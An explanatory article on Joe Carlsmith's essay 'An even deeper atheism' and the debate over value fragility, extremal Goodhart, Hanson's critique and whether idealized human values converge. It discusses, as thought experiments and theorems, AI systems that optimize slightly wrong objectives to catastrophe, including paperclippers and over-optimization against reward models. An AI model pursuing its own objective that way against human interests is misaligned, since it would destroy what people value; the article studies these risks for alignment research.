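# "An even deeper atheism": Joe Carlsmith on whether idealized human values can be trusted

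## The essay and the ideas it starts from

*An even deeper atheism* is a January 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI and whether human values can be trusted. It starts from a familiar argument for fearing advanced AI, which holds that a very powerful agent will push the world as far as it can towards whatever it values, and that if those values are even slightly off, the future will be worth next to nothing. Carlsmith applies this argument to people. Their values differ from one another's too, so he asks why anyone should trust another person with the future if nobody should trust an AI whose values are slightly off.

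This question seems to lead to the view that each person should see everyone else as a threat once enough power is at stake. Carlsmith describes a "momentum" towards that view in a set of premises he associates mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much to popularize the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Carlsmith does not hold the view himself, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who accepts the premises needs some explanation of why they don't lead to it, such as a premise that can be weakened or evidence that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough.

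The essay is the fifth of ten in a series about how agents with different values should treat one another as AI grows more powerful. *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the introduction to the series, sets out the order of the essays. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) The first essay is about gentleness towards animals, aliens and AIs, and about its dangers. Carlsmith's example is Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them, and was eaten by one. The second essay introduces deep atheism, the third looks at the hunger for control it can produce, and the fourth takes up a critique by the economist Robin Hanson. The sixth, "Being nicer than Clippy", is about the liberal norms by which people with different values already live together. The seventh replies to C. S. Lewis, who thought that anti-realists about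 morality become tyrants when they try to shape the values of later generations. The next two explore a receptive, nature-loving sensibility that Carlsmith calls "green". He closed the series in June 2024 with *Loving a world you don’t trust*, where he says how much of deep atheism he accepts.

### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith describes shallow atheism as disbelief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Deep atheism is a more thorough refusal to trust, which extends to Nature and to intelligence on its own. Yudkowsky is his model example of a deep atheist.

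The mistrust of Nature begins with atheism. Believers in a perfect creator can assume there is some good behind everything that exists, even when nobody can see what it is. Without a creator, a thing might still be good, but one needs a reason to think so. Carlsmith adds an argument about starting probabilities. If someone shakes a box of sand and the only good outcome is a sandcastle, the result is probably not good, because very few arrangements of sand are castles. Most of the others are neutral rather than bad. He calls this argument far from rigorous, and it depends on one's ethics, since someone who wants only the absence of suffering will be happy with almost any arrangement of sand.

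Starting probabilities also stop mattering fairly soon once one looks at the world, so the conclusion depends mostly on evidence, and there is plenty of it. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. One of Yudkowsky's examples is weaker. He reports that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, but in the table that Carlsmith checked, those beetles ate their young less than the control group did. However, the table gives averages, and Wade also wrote that some of the small populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others matured more slowly or bred less.

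Trust can still be rational. A person who goes strictly by evidence might find that her parents are sane and her city is safe, and relax. Vigilance has drawbacks, and the mere possibility of danger does not show that it is worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky conflates a rule of good reasoning (do not believe something because the alternative would be horrible) with a set of findings about how much trust particular things deserve. Someone can follow the rule strictly and still dispute the findings.

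Yudkowsky has enormous respect for what intelligence can achieve but no confidence in it as a source of ends. Many people who expect nothing from Nature still believe that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is worth doing. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks no moral facts exist independently of what agents value. Suppose two people disagree about eating animals, and still disagree after correcting every factual mistake and every error in their reasoning. A realist will say that one of them is still wrong, as if they disagreed about a sum, while an anti-realist will say that nothing beyond their own values is left to settle the question.

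If that is right, intelligence can inform an agent and make it more consistent, but it always serves values that came from somewhere else. In a lecture on the series at Stanford, Carlsmith (2024), who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the example of a chess engine. However strong it becomes, it will go on playing chess and never conclude that it ought to help the meek. He also sketched a mechanism, in which one part of a mind sorts situations into kinds and a connection links that part to the mind's behaviour. A builder could connect almost any kind of situation to action, and better sorting would not change the connection. This is an intuition about what is possible, and it can't be used to predict which values a given training method will produce.

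As Carlsmith notes, the argument depends on a narrower claim than anti-realism, namely that intelligent agents do not arrive at the same values as they get smarter. Some kinds of moral realism are compatible with this claim. Some realists think that moral facts have no effect on the natural world, which makes it a mystery how anyone could know them and gives no reason to expect an AI to find them. Others think that a clever AI would know the moral facts but might still not care about them. Only a realist who thinks that reason both reveals the good and motivates those who see it has grounds for relying on intelligence alone. That realist predicts that advanced aliens and AIs will come to agree with us about ethics, much as we expect them to agree about mathematics. A realist might complain that Carlsmith makes the position sound more mystical than it needs to be, since nobody thinks of numbers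 as hidden in a remote realm, and any advanced reasoner would probably come to use them. That is a fair point about the metaphysics, but it doesn't change the prediction, which the deep atheist expects to be wrong.

Carlsmith's view is close to Yudkowsky's, though less certain. In the closing essay, Carlsmith calls anti-realism "by far my best-guess view", but he also wants humanity to be in a position to notice if it is false.

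### Can anyone distrust the universe?

Distrusting Nature is somewhat odd, because trust and distrust look like attitudes towards persons, who can be loyal or betray us. Someone who feels let down by the universe still seems to think of it as a person. On this objection, a thorough atheist would stop imagining a person and have nothing left to distrust. Carlsmith's prose rather invites the objection, since it describes a dead-eyed Nature who eats her babies for breakfast.

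Carlsmith's definition of trust withstands the objection better than his imagery does. In the closing essay, he says that by trustworthy he means something like "can be counted on to end up good", and a rope can be trustworthy in that sense. Climbers rely on ropes without testing them at every step, and they can be wrong to do so even though ropes have no intentions. He also separates trust in this sense from love and loyalty. A father may love his five-year-old without trusting him with the family's finances. So the objection fails against deep atheism as a forecast. It has more force against deep atheism as a mood, the sense of being an orphan in the cosmos, because expecting the cosmos to be indifferent does not by itself determine how anyone should feel about it.

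In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) is mostly interested in the mood. He observes that when a child dies of leukemia, the parents' gut-level stance towards the universe changes, but their estimate of infant mortality does not. Nielsen also thinks the term "deep atheism" is a misnomer. C. S. Lewis still believed in God after his wife's death but came to fear that God was cruel, so for a while he was a deep atheist without being an atheist. Einstein was more or less the reverse, since he did not believe in a personal God but had great faith that the universe was orderly and knowable. Nielsen's best alternative is "cosmic pessimist", but he is not happy with that either.

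Nielsen calls his position optimistic cosmism. He holds that the universe may be indifferent to us, but that, surprisingly, tiny physical systems such as human beings can understand it and build safe places inside it, protected by immune systems, courts and armies. This conflicts with deep atheism less than it first appears to, since these are all defences that somebody or something has to maintain. The two positions differ over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, roughly the idea that the technologies open to a civilization include one that will destroy it. If that is true, the same properties of the universe that allow safe places also doom them. Nielsen says that the prospect of superintelligent AI has been testing his optimism.

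Nielsen also suggests that friendliness may be a parochial notion, a quirk of how mammals evolved, and that what the wasp does to the caterpillar is terrible only by our standards. He takes this to show that "is deep atheism correct?" is far from a well-formed scientific question. An anti-realist can accept that friendliness is parochial and still ask the question, because it is about whether the universe can be relied on to produce what *we* value.

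### What is left to trust

Yudkowsky does trust human values, and he can do so without assuming that they happen to match some cosmic truth. Nature is indifferent, but it produced creatures who care about pleasure, love and friendship, in surroundings where they could find these things. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

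The values in question are usually *idealized values*, or values on reflection, rather than the ones people have today. An agent's idealized values are what it would value after thinking with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. Aristotle defended slavery, but if he would have rejected it after hearing all the facts and arguments, then opposition to slavery is one of his idealized values.

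A *paperclipper* is an agent whose ideal future is worthless by one's own values. The name comes from an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and turns everything within reach into them, including people. Any other pointless object would serve the example as well. The term is relative, since a galaxy full of happy families is worthless by the AI's values.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a supremely powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. Suppose a town votes for a dam because nobody realizes that the ground under it will give way. An AI that followed CEV would not build the dam, despite the vote, because the townspeople would reject it if they knew. Carlsmith quotes a later formulation in which Yudkowsky describes an AI that wants "exactly what we extrapolated-want" and is therefore safe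 to leave in charge of the galaxies. This depends on who "we" are and whether our extrapolated wants agree. The townspeople would agree about the dam because they all want to stay alive, but CEV requires much more agreement than that.

### Hanson's critique

Carlsmith is sympathetic to Yudkowsky, and says in the third essay that he started worrying about AI largely because of him. But in that essay he is also bothered by how alike the good humans and the dangerous AIs look in a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture. Both want to control the universe, and they differ only in what they want it for.

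Hanson complains that people who fear AI are "othering" it. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* gives Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both expectations and concludes that the extra fear is partiality towards one's own group.

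Hanson gives two arguments. The first is that AIs will resemble us more than people worried about AI think, because companies will design them to fit into roles made for humans, and laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI can do a human job without anything like human values, and the laws that protect people may not hold if AIs have most of the hard power. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay added that Hanson also doubts that AIs would band together against humans, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. Carlsmith's reconstruction leaves this out.

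Carlsmith takes Hanson's second argument more seriously. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and in Hanson's view they changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological upheaval, with careful reflection playing little part. He expects these forces to continue, so even without AI, people ten generations from now may have values that we would find alien. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how appalled the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world after thinking it over. But if Hanson is right, someone who wants the future to be good would naturally conclude that we should control our descendants' values *more*, and Hanson wants the opposite.

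Hanson resists that conclusion by pointing out that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we had not interfered with their values. A better test, he argues, is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle would thank us for ending slavery, but Hanson can make little use of that argument because he denies that reflection drove the change in values.

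The critique therefore fails as an argument for letting go, but Carlsmith still thinks it identifies a real unease about anyone steering what later minds will care about. Some of this unease is confused, because creating one person instead of another does not brainwash the one who never existed. He adds in a note that the worry about brainwashing is more serious for AI training, because today's methods do not simply create a mind from scratch.

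Hanson's argument depends on values drifting over generations until humans are as strange to us as the AIs we fear. In the fifth essay, Carlsmith adds another of Yudkowsky's ideas, that value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized intensely for one set of values is worth little by the standards of a slightly different set. If this holds however small the difference, the problem arises even between two people alive today, because their values already differ slightly.

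## Why small differences in values might matter under extreme optimization

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human value has many dimensions, some of which matter so much that losing just one would make the future worthless. Carlsmith repeats three of his examples. An AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. An AI that did not care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a pleasant life. An AI that did not value consciousness might build a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything.

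Some of these futures are worse than others. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he would still strongly prefer them to paperclips. Yudkowsky also makes a much more general claim. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes. He says that if someone began to alter those bytes, the value of the future an AI built from the description would fall rapidly. This claim covers small errors in many directions, so three examples in which a whole component of value is missing give it little support. Carlsmith looked for a general argument, and the closest he found was extremal Goodhart.

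### Extremal Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Extremal Goodhart is the version of the law for extreme cases. Ordinary people who walk more tend to be healthier, but someone who walks 100,000 steps a day is probably wrecking his knees. The link between steps and health held only over the range where people had observed it.

Carlsmith applies this to values. Suppose an agent's utility function is slightly wrong but correlates well with the true one across familiar outcomes. A very powerful agent searches a far larger space of outcomes, and somewhere in that space the correlation fails. If it fails completely, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of an outcome's true value, and one should expect the outcome to be only as valuable as a random one is on average. For Yudkowsky, a random arrangement of matter is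 about as interesting as the shaken box of sand. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, since someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation fails.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that explanation. In it, every possible outcome has a true value V and an error X, which are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. The agent wants to maximize U = V + X. U and V have a correlation of about 0.71, so the agent's values are a decent guide to the true ones over ordinary outcomes.

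If V and X both follow a normal distribution, the expected true value of an outcome is exactly half its score. If V stays normal but X follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its variance at 1, the correlation is still 0.71. This t distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

| Agent's score U | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
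|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

An outcome can score 10 by having a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is normally distributed, the even split is about 70 billion times more likely, because two fairly large numbers are much more likely than one enormous one. If the error has heavy tails, the outcome that is all error is about 18,000 times more likely than the even split. High scores are also more common with heavy tails. About one outcome in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with about one in a trillion when the error is normal.

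Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They studied outcomes whose score passes a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, expected true value falls back to its ordinary average, as Carlsmith's argument predicts. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound, and the argument is badly wrong. We can't tell from the correlation over familiar outcomes which case applies.

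Kwa and colleagues also tested two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly good news about those two models, but weak evidence about the errors that would matter here, those about the value of entire futures.

Both the calculation and the two theorems assume that error and true value are independent. In the example, an agent can increase the error without affecting true value. A real agent has limited matter and energy, and whatever it uses for the mistaken part of its values is unavailable for the rest. Dependence can also prevent the favourable result when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error is normal and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only in outcomes whose true value lies between -1 and 1. The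 highest scores then come almost entirely from those outcomes, so in the limit expected true value cannot exceed 1. They suspect that dependence also explains an earlier experiment, in which training a language model harder against a small reward model eventually made its answers worse.

### Values with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built the competition for resources into their model. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so past some point, increasing one means decreasing another. The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the AI could lower it a little and use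 the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only two of these to optimize. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two they choose.

A further theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call compactness, is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also describe ways to avoid this problem, such as letting people revise the objective while the AI works.

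The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit how much of both the world can have. An AI that optimizes only for happiness will end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the AI eliminates all beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first goes wrong. It also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and optimization can do harm even where such a limit exists.

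Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature omitted from the objective is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Neth stresses that this is only a long-run result and doesn't establish how soon the decline happens.

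Consciousness fits Actual Balance well, since most people would think a world without it was worse than this one. But the theorem also requires that consciousness compete with the things the AI wants. If consciousness came automatically with intelligent behaviour, an AI indifferent to it would have no reason to get rid of it, and Yudkowsky's example would be much weaker.

Carlsmith knew the basic idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system optimizing some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Carlsmith says in a note that this "really doesn't cut it." He doesn't explain why, but the remark applies only to values that omit something completely, and values can also differ in subtler ways. Neth makes a similar complaint about the formal model, which is that a mistaken objective might include every feature that matters but give them the wrong weights.

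### Values with nothing missing

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world with ever greater power. They call the agent's value function catastrophic if expected human value approaches its lowest possible level as the agent's power grows, whatever the world's starting state and whatever optimization method the agent uses. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected human value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

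In one version of the test, the agent must want more of every attribute that people care about. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the range of possible worlds is bounded, an agent can pass this test and still bring human value down to η if and only if some world on the efficient frontier is worth η or less to people. The efficient frontier consists of the worlds in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and wants both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as its budget allows and nobody enjoys them. Some value functions rise with both attributes and still rank this end highest.

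The damage has limits, however. An agent that passes this test will at least reach the frontier, so it does not waste resources. It can bring about the worst possible world only if the range of possible worlds has a peculiar shape, which Cross and colleagues call "possible, but not terribly natural".

Their other two tests limit how often the agent's values disagree with human ones. For example, an AI that controls two railway switches has four possible settings. It might agree with people about three of them but give its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. In general, if the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that tolerates disagreement about even one state. If people do regard some states as perfect, the test gives some protection, because the agent must also misjudge every one of those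 states. With continuous values over a continuous world, no limit on the rate of disagreement is strict enough unless it forbids disagreement entirely, because one can always take the human value function and add a spike at its lowest point, so thin that the test will almost never hit it.

These theorems establish that small errors can be disastrous, but not that they usually are, which is closer to what Yudkowsky claimed. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the function with the spike as unnatural. To say how likely such functions are, we would need to know which value functions a training process tends to produce. A general preference for simpler functions doesn't settle the matter, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

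Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about typical errors. They ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely pursue it. The minimum they derive is the product of two quantities, one that grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome and another that grows with the number of alternatives the agent needs in case some safe outcomes are unattainable. In their example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes.

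To get this result, they assume that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Someone who learned that torture was bad in Paris would learn nothing about torture in Lyon. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by putting outcomes into known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that the minimum would probably still be very large. But even in this version, learning the value of one group gives no information about the others. This is a strong assumption in an argument about whether values generalize, because an agent that could extend what it had learned to new kinds of cases might need far less information.

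### Slightly different in what way?

The researcher Katja Grace objects to Yudkowsky's examples on roughly these grounds. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, she points out that human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose does not look like a face. But computers that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Forgetting a whole feature is the sort of mistake people make when they write a description by hand.

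*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training always leaves some deviation from the intended objective, however well the developers specify it. Grace can accept this because she is asking what the deviations look like.

The difficulty with her comparison is that a program that draws faces normally produces typical ones, while an optimizer looks for the most extreme case. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates some part of an image classifier, without constraining it to look natural, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. A system can recognize ordinary faces well and still give its top score to something that is not a face. So Grace has a good reply to the examples of missing dimensions, but it is less clear that she has answered extremal Goodhart.

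Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of this debate is confused because people treat "is value fragile?" as a complete question. He says fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when something earlier changes, so to measure it, one has to specify what changes and how the rest of the system responds. Value might be fragile to changes in the utility function of an agent that maximizes it, but robust to changes in the training of an agent that is still learning.

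The mathematics supports him. If an agent's utility function never differs from the true one by more than ε on any outcome, then maximizing it loses at most 2ε of true value. At worst, the agent overrates its favourite outcome by ε and underrates the best one by ε. A utility function whose largest error is small therefore does little harm, but one that is rarely wrong can still be catastrophic if its few errors are large, as the railway switches and the thin spike show.

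Someone who believes value is fragile can reply that we can test only for the second kind of closeness, because a test covers a sample of outcomes and a powerful agent can choose from all of them. That seems right, but it shows only how little testing can guarantee. It doesn't settle whether two people, or a person and an AI, would in fact assign hugely different value to some attainable future.

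### Does the optimization have to be extreme?

Most of these theorems describe a limit in which the agent's power grows forever or the optimization runs to completion. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that for every wrong goal there is some dangerous amount of optimization from the claim that a single amount is dangerous for every wrong goal. The first claim could be true even if, for many slightly wrong goals, the dangerous amount were more than physics allows.

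Moderate optimization can also do good. In the table above, an outcome that scores 2 is better on average than a random one, even when the error has heavy tails. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information an objective can contain about what people want, however small, there is an objective within that limit that does better than acting without any information, if it is optimized with suitable restraint. This holds as long as some of the uninformed ways of acting would turn out better than others.

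Carlsmith returned to the question later in 2024. He noted that even mild optimization for paperclips produces very little that people value. This is weak evidence that slight differences in values matter without extreme optimization, because paperclips are a long way from human values. He suggested imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of each. Over a limited range of choices, it would mostly do what an AI with the right ideas would do. Their choices would diverge much only under a wide and intense search, so Carlsmith thinks that some degree of extremity is needed for slight differences to matter. He considers it an open question how much is needed, and for which differences.

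He also doubts that powerful agents must optimize so intensely. In the usual story, an agent maximizes a utility function that keeps rising with every additional galaxy. But an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have little use for the rest. An agent that wants at least one paperclip differs only slightly, in one sense, from an agent that wants as many as possible, and the second agent's ideal future would fully satisfy the first.

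Carlsmith sees a puzzle in the hope for milder optimization, because a less optimized future is worse by an agent's own standards. An agent sure of its values would need some reason to stop early. Uncertainty about what is valuable could provide one, as could concern for others who want something different.

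## Whether idealized human values would converge

People disagree about values now, but many of their disagreements rest on mistakes about facts, or on arguments that one side has never heard. If careful reflection would remove the rest as well, value fragility gives nobody a reason to fear other people's idealized values. Carlsmith asks what entitles anyone to expect that. His argument runs roughly like this:

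1. Value is fragile, and the argument for this from extremal Goodhart sets no limit on which differences in values it covers.
2. People's values differ.
3. If moral anti-realism is true, nothing constrains an agent's reflection except its starting point and the demand for coherence, which many different sets of values could meet.
4. So people who start from different values may end up with different values, even if they make no mistakes.
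5. Anyone who would trust humans but not AIs therefore needs some evidence that human values converge on reflection, at least closely enough to escape the first premise.

Carlsmith objects that convergence is "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and a deep atheist should be suspicious of convenient hypotheses. None of this establishes that human values diverge.

The third premise comes from Yudkowsky's own account of how AIs go wrong. When an agent has a false belief, its failed predictions give it evidence to correct the belief, but no similar feedback corrects its utility function. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that the first AI minds will be a mess of interconnected parts with no separate component for goals, and that their final values will depend on the details of how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith points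 out that this description also fits human minds. Humans start closer to one another than to an AI because they share bodies, genes, brains and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that they start close enough for their idealized values to converge.

### Where people seem to diverge

Some futures that Yudkowsky presents as obvious disasters have human supporters. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a life in an experience machine, or the best experience repeated forever. If they would still accept these things after ideal reflection, they are paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky, but nobody knows whether they would.

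The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Moral theories similarly agree about ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit those cases. They diverge at the extremes. In Alexander's examples, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious moralist would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

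People who think alike can still want very different things. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups reason similarly and belong to the same blogging communities, but Carlsmith describes one as wanting a universe of bliss and the other as wanting nothingness. Value fragility can hold in only one direction, though. A strict negative utilitarian could accept a universe of pure bliss because it contains no suffering, while an empty universe would have none of the happiness a classical utilitarian wants.

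Classical utilitarians might also split among themselves. Carlsmith wonders what would stop them from dividing into supporters of hedonium-1, hedonium-2 and so on, where "hedonium" is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and each camp has a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure. Perhaps people would reflect in ways designed to avoid conclusions that depend on such accidents. He answers that this is one more convenient hypothesis, and that an anti-realist has to tolerate some accidents anyway. But the example works only if the camps' ideas of pleasure differ in kind. If they disagree only about which arrangement produces more pleasure per atom, each will think the other's universe somewhat wasteful but far from worthless.

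Selfishness is a more ordinary problem. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they could both correct every factual error without their values getting any closer. Most people are less selfish than that, but they still care most about themselves and those near them. One hope is that these desires are fairly easy to satisfy, so that in a rich enough future people would spend nearly everything on impartial ends. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare this hope with what billionaires do now. At a 5% return, the world's billionaires would earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is discouraging, though it is only weak evidence about how people millions of times richer would behave. Carlsmith raises a different worry, that if human desires can be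 satisfied in this way, perhaps an AI's can too, and then humans have no special claim to trust.

### Down to the present self

Someone persuaded by all this will distrust strangers, then friends, and then her own future self. She might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, and come out with slightly different values for no good reason. If slight differences are enough to ruin everything, she can trust only the person she is at this moment to rule the universe, and she would have to act before her values change. Carlsmith treats this as comedy, but it follows from the premises unless something blocks it. He calls the result a yet deeper atheism, which trusts only "the Self-Right-Now".

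A reader of the essay replied that even this self is not trustworthy, because power corrupts. The reader was not sure that anyone could safely have unlimited power, and didn't know how to reflect well without many peers. This removes the last exception to the distrust without giving us a reason to trust anybody else. But it undermines the practical conclusion, because someone who takes over the world first and plans to reflect afterwards may have got rid of the peers she needed to reflect with.

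Yudkowsky had already rejected the present self as a guide in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined what advice members of al-Qaeda would give to an atheist about to build a superintelligence. They would like to tell him to obey the Qur'an, but he would never listen, so they would tell him not to trust "the self of this passing moment", to work out what he would want if he knew more and had grown wiser, and to include the rest of the world. Yudkowsky proposed to take this advice himself. His version of reflection is also social, since it depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

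### Two claims that come apart

Later in 2024, Carlsmith distinguished value fragility from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies will end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection. The essay had conflated the two, but either could be true without the other.

| Is value fragile? | Do slight differences survive reflection? | What follows for two slightly different people |
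|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each would find the other's ideal future nearly worthless |
| Yes | No | They would want the same future, if both reflected well |
| No | Yes | They would want different futures, each good by the other's standards |
| No | No | They would want the same future, and small errors on the way would cost little |

Only the top row supports the even deeper atheism. Someone who thinks humans are safe but slightly misaligned AIs are deadly belongs in the second row, because if value is not fragile, the slightly misaligned AI is not so deadly either. The second row's own weakness is that people have to actually do the reflecting. A person who gained enormous power and optimized for whatever he wanted that day could still ruin the future for everyone else and for his own wiser self.

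Carlsmith's best guess is that slight differences often do not survive idealization, so that small variations on a single person would end up with the same values. This helps most at the far end of the regress, since it suggests that a bout of indigestion would not change anyone's idealized values. It helps less with strangers, who differ from one another much more.

### The psychology people share

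Yudkowsky's optimism about humans rests largely on their shared psychology. In his 2008 essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he imagines Bob and Sally arguing about abortion. Each thinks most people would agree with them if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. Either could be wrong about what their own values imply. For instance, Bob's opinion might be left over from a religious upbringing, which he himself would not accept as a reason. So they have something to argue about even if anti-realism is true.

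Yudkowsky concedes that Bob and Sally might have irreconcilable values, and that some psychopaths, even fully informed, might refuse a pill that would make them care about others. But he thinks it extreme to say of another human that "we are only different optimization processes", and would reserve that description for paperclip maximizers. This seems right as advice about how to argue with people, but it isn't evidence that they would end up agreeing. One commenter asked Yudkowsky what data had convinced him that human minds were so alike, and whether he would tell a gay person that, with full information, they would take a pill to change their orientation.

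Yudkowsky's Bob treats his morality and Sally's as the same if they match "up to the third decimal place". That precision is enough for an argument about abortion, but it may not be enough for deciding what to do with the galaxies if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says elsewhere.

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that shared intuitions would outweigh theories. On this view, people's abstract theories mostly rationalize what they would do anyway. People disagree about whether it is right to endanger one life to save ten, but they might act much alike in a job where they regularly faced that choice. Alexander's train lines would then show where theories lead, and people might get off before the end. The reader offered this as a guess, and it is reasonable, since few utilitarians seem keen on the rats. But our intuitions come from ordinary life and offer little guidance about galaxies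 full of unfamiliar minds, so people would have to rely largely on theories there.

### What CEV does when people disagree

Yudkowsky designed CEV with disagreement in mind, rather than assuming that human values would converge. The Alignment Forum's entry on the proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes him as saying that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of what people would want. Where reflection could lead to different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and let people choose.

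In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want, and "muddle" for self-contradiction. Wishes cohere when many people would strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and few would strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to bring one about. If there is too much spread and muddle to work with, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky doubted some of this before he published it, and came to think that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the AI's initial design.

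These precautions make failed convergence less dangerous, but they don't make convergence more likely. An AI that acts only where humanity agrees might prevent extinction but have no agreed use for most of the universe. A shutdown also doesn't protect against the next AI, whose builders may be less careful. Yudkowsky considers that different ways of defining what people would want might lead to different stable endpoints, and he accepts this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." This is sensible, but it assumes that several different endpoints would be good, which is hard to reconcile with a strict view of value fragility.

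### Reflection without a common destination

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely even under good conditions. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal, so wanting them doesn't show that people share the same ultimate goals. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With much more power, the first might turn lives into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in them. People also agree partly because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

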